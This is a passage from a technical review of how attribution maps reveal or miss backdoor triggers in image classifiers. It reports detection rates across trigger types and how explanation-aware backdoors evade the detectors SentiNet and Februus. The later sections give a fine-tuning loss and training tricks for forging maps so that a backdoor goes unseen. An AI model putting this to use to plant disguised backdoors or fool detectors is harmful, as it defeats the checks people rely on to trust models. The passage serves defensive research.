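The last three methods alter parts of the image and record how the prediction changes. LIME does this to irregular regions of similar pixels. LIME and guided backpropagation had the best overlap overall, but no method was best in every experiment. Some of the figures are hard to believe. For example, with circles in random positions, LIME's overlap was 0.0007, yet replacing the regions it highlighted restored the prediction 81% of the time.

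Guided backpropagation's good result is somewhat suspect because its maps can depend very little on the network's weights. The method tends to pick out edges, and a grey square on an X-ray has sharp edges. Measuring how much the maps overlap with the same squares on a model without a backdoor would show how much of the overlap comes from the edges alone.

Grad-CAM did badly both here and in BackX. Kiourti and colleagues also built a detector on Grad-CAM and tested it on one traffic-sign model with a square trigger, where it caught 70.7% of triggered inputs while MISA caught all of them. This isn't surprising, since Grad-CAM's grid is so coarse, but it matters because two well-known detectors, SentiNet and Februus, rely on Grad-CAM.

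### Obvious triggers aren't easier to find

Larger triggers can be harder for attribution maps to reveal. In the X-ray study, widening the square from 20 to 60 pixels reduced the overlap for four of the seven methods and made every method worse at restoring the prediction. When MISA used only pixels, it caught 93.6% of triggered inputs with 3 × 3 patches but 74.3% with 8 × 8 patches. This may be because the model needs only part of a large trigger, so a map can leave out the rest, which may still be enough to activate the backdoor. That would explain how occlusion could have an overlap of 0.54 with the large square but restore only 16% of predictions.

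Yang and colleagues varied the visibility of a fixed pattern from barely visible to opaque. Greater visibility didn't improve trigger recall. They suggest that a clear trigger is so easy to learn that the model doesn't have to adjust its weights very precisely to detect it.

Faintness probably makes a trigger harder to find mainly when it also weakens the backdoor. This would explain why Schulth and colleagues had more trouble with faint stickers. Their faintest stickers produced an attack success rate of only 26%, while the backdoor in BackX worked at least 98.7% of the time at every visibility.

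The poisoning rate had little effect on the maps either. Yang and colleagues varied it from 0.1% to 10%, apparently of the whole training set, and trigger recall changed only slightly. A map describes what the model relies on for one input, so once the model relies on the trigger, it shouldn't matter much how many poisoned images it was trained on. Heatmap clustering therefore probably failed at 2% because of the clustering step. The maps may well have highlighted the sticker, but there were too few of them to form a separate cluster.

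### Triggers without a bright spot

Attribution maps are much less useful when the trigger has no particular location. The table shows the share of triggered inputs MISA caught when it used only the pixels and when it used the inner layers.

| Trigger | Pixels only | Inner layers |
|---|---|---|
| Patch at the bottom | 93.0% | 99.3% |
| Patch in the centre | 68.1% | 89.1% |
| Scattered pixels | 67.8% | 97.6% |
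| Noise over the whole image | 85.4% | 89.3% |
| Instagram filter | 0.3% | 94.0% |
| Smooth pattern over the whole image | 0.0% | 98.8% |

A photo filter changes every pixel a little, so there is no region to cut out and paste, but it can still produce a few strong features inside the network, which MISA can transplant into other images. Detection depends on which layer the defender examines. On the traffic-sign models, MISA detected 98.9% of triggered inputs at layer 12 and 0.2% at layer 20.

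*Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks* (Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars, 2026) compared three triggers in medical images, each with about 10% of the data poisoned. The first trigger changes every black background pixel in a brain scan from 0 to 1, which nobody would notice, and it worked every time. Gradient saliency showed that the model was relying on the background, but guided Grad-CAM and a method that multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value highlighted other areas. The multiplication method probably failed because a pixel value of 1 is close to zero, so even a large gradient there produces a small score.

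Gradient saliency also highlighted some of the background in a tumour scan that didn't contain the trigger. If this happens regularly, a defender could notice a backdoor before seeing a triggered input.

The second trigger, which shifts pixels slightly in a smooth random pattern, had an ASR of 96%. To test the maps, Nikulins and colleagues removed or restored pixels in order of their scores and recorded the model's confidence. The results were noisy for all three methods. The distortion affects the same tissue that the model uses for its ordinary diagnosis, so a map can't easily separate the two.

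The third trigger was pen marks on photographs of skin lesions. All the maps clearly highlighted the marks, and the ASR was again 96%. But doctors make such marks for ordinary reasons. Before the researchers changed the labels, 294 of the 335 marked images showed benign lesions and 41 showed malignant ones. A model trained on equal numbers of benign and malignant lesions could easily learn from those images that pen marks mean "benign", even without an attacker. Its map would highlight the marks just as clearly. Rulers, date stamps and black borders could have the same effect. The map shows that the model relies on a bad clue, but to tell whether someone planted it, the defender has to check where the images and labels came from.

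### A trigger on top of the object

If the trigger covers the part of the image the model normally uses, the attribution map may look normal. MISA's results give some support for this. Using only pixels, it caught 68.1% of triggered inputs when the patch was in the centre, compared with 89.3% at the top and 93.0% at the bottom. The SVM flagged nearly every triggered image in the tests that reported its results separately, so the pasting test probably caused most of the misses. The cut-out may have included pieces of the object or left out part of the trigger.

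The pattern is the opposite on chest X-rays, where maps from six of the seven methods overlapped better with a small square in the centre than with one in the corner. However, the middle of a chest X-ray is mostly heart and spine, while the signs of pneumonia are in the lungs, so a central trigger doesn't necessarily cover them. A better test would compare the maps with the same patch on the most important region of each image and then on an unimportant one.

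### Training the model to give a false map

An attacker can also make attribution maps fail deliberately. Some earlier attacks on saliency maps changed an input slightly so that its map became one the attacker had chosen, while its prediction stayed the same. Others altered the model itself, for example to make a model that discriminated by sex or race give those features low scores.

Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, in *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, combined this with a backdoor, so that the trigger controls both the prediction and the map. They start with a normal trained model and fine-tune it with the loss

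$$\mathcal{L}(x,y;\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,\ell\left(f_\theta(x),\,y\right) + \lambda\, d\left(h(x;\theta),\, r_x\right)$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. In the second, $h(x;\theta)$ is the map that the current model produces for $x$, $r_x$ is the map the attacker wants, and $d$ measures the difference between them. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the map matters. For clean images, $r_x$ is the original model's map, so nothing looks different until the trigger appears. For triggered images, the attacker has three main options:

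| Attack | Label | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Forced map | Unchanged | A fixed pattern, such as a square |
| Misleading map | Target class | A fixed pattern, meaningless blobs or the reverse of the true map |
| Full disguise | Target class | The original model's map of the image without the trigger |

Minimising this loss often requires second derivatives, because the map itself is often computed from gradients. ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, have a second derivative of zero almost everywhere, which provides no useful signal for training. Noppel and colleagues therefore replaced the ReLUs with a smooth approximation during fine-tuning and restored them afterwards.

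The attacks targeted gradient saliency, Grad-CAM and a method based on LRP, on a CIFAR-10 model with 91.9% accuracy. The trigger was a 4 × 4 square. In the forced-map attack, triggered images produced a square-shaped map, but accuracy on them fell to between 82% and 89%. A single model could also learn four triggers, each with its own map. The misleading-map attack had an attack success rate of at least 99.4%.

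Full disguise had an attack success rate of at least 99.8%, with clean accuracy between 90.9% and 91.9%. The forged Grad-CAM maps were close to the originals, with a mean squared error of 0.11. Gradient saliency was harder to control, with an error of 0.61, although the error was already 0.39 on clean images.

The best way to disguise the attack depends on the task. In malware detection, keeping the original map would be a mistake, because an analyst would see malicious features listed for a program classified as harmless. Noppel and colleagues instead used a misleading map that highlighted harmless features.

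### Getting past SentiNet and Februus

SentiNet cuts out the region that Grad-CAM highlights and pastes it onto clean images to see whether it changes their predictions. The highlighted region and the trigger had an overlap score of 0.71 with an ordinary backdoor, but at most 0.01 with full disguise. SentiNet therefore pasted parts of a dog or truck instead of the trigger. A classifier trained on its measurements separated triggered from clean inputs with 99% accuracy for the ordinary backdoor, but 61% to 65% for the fully disguised one, where guessing would give 50%.

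Februus removes the highlighted region and has an image generator fill the gap. This cut an ordinary backdoor's ASR from 100% to 6.3%, but the disguised backdoor's ASR stayed above 99% because the trigger was still in the image.

These attackers need much more power than those who only add poisoned images to a dataset. The victim's normal training doesn't compute attribution maps, so poisoned images alone can't add the second term to its loss. Noppel and colleagues assume the attacker controls training, as the contractor in *BadNets* does, or can replace the finished model. A company that trains its own model on suspect data has less reason to worry about forged maps, though it may still face triggers that don't show up well in maps.

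### Checking a map that may be false

Adding noise to the input doesn't do much to stop the attack. Clean accuracy began to fall at a noise level of 0.25 standard deviations, but the attack success rate didn't begin to fall until 2.5. Averaging the gradient maps of 50 noisy copies made the forgery slightly worse, but when Noppel and colleagues included the averaging in the attacker's training, the forgery worked as well as before.

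Comparing several attribution methods is more promising. In the forced-map attack, a model trained to forge Grad-CAM maps had an average error of 0.04 on Grad-CAM and 2.3 on gradient saliency, so an analyst who used both would probably notice the disagreement. The attacker can train the model to forge maps for all three methods at once, which brought every error down to 0.05 or less. But the attacker doesn't know which methods the analyst will use, and preparing for all of them would take a lot of computing. Unmanipulated maps also disagree quite often, so disagreement justifies investigating but doesn't prove an attack.

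In explanation-aware adversarial training, a developer searches for small input changes that distort an attribution map and penalises the model for the distortion. This is meant to counter attackers who manipulate the inputs of an honestly trained model. A contractor who controls the training can leave it out, or make the forged map stable under small input changes too. A customer could apply it to a delivered model using trusted data, but it isn't clear that this would remove the link between the trigger and the false map.

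It may be harder to fool methods that cover parts of the image and measure how the prediction changes, such as occlusion maps and TRIM, which fills in one region at a time. Noppel and colleagues attacked methods that use the model's gradients and internal activations, which can change without changing the prediction. But if the trigger determines the prediction, covering it should change the prediction. To avoid this, the model would have to keep choosing the target class after the trigger was covered. Occlusion maps and TRIM are slower than Grad-CAM and no better suited to triggers that cover the whole image, and nobody seems to have tested them against a fully disguised backdoor.
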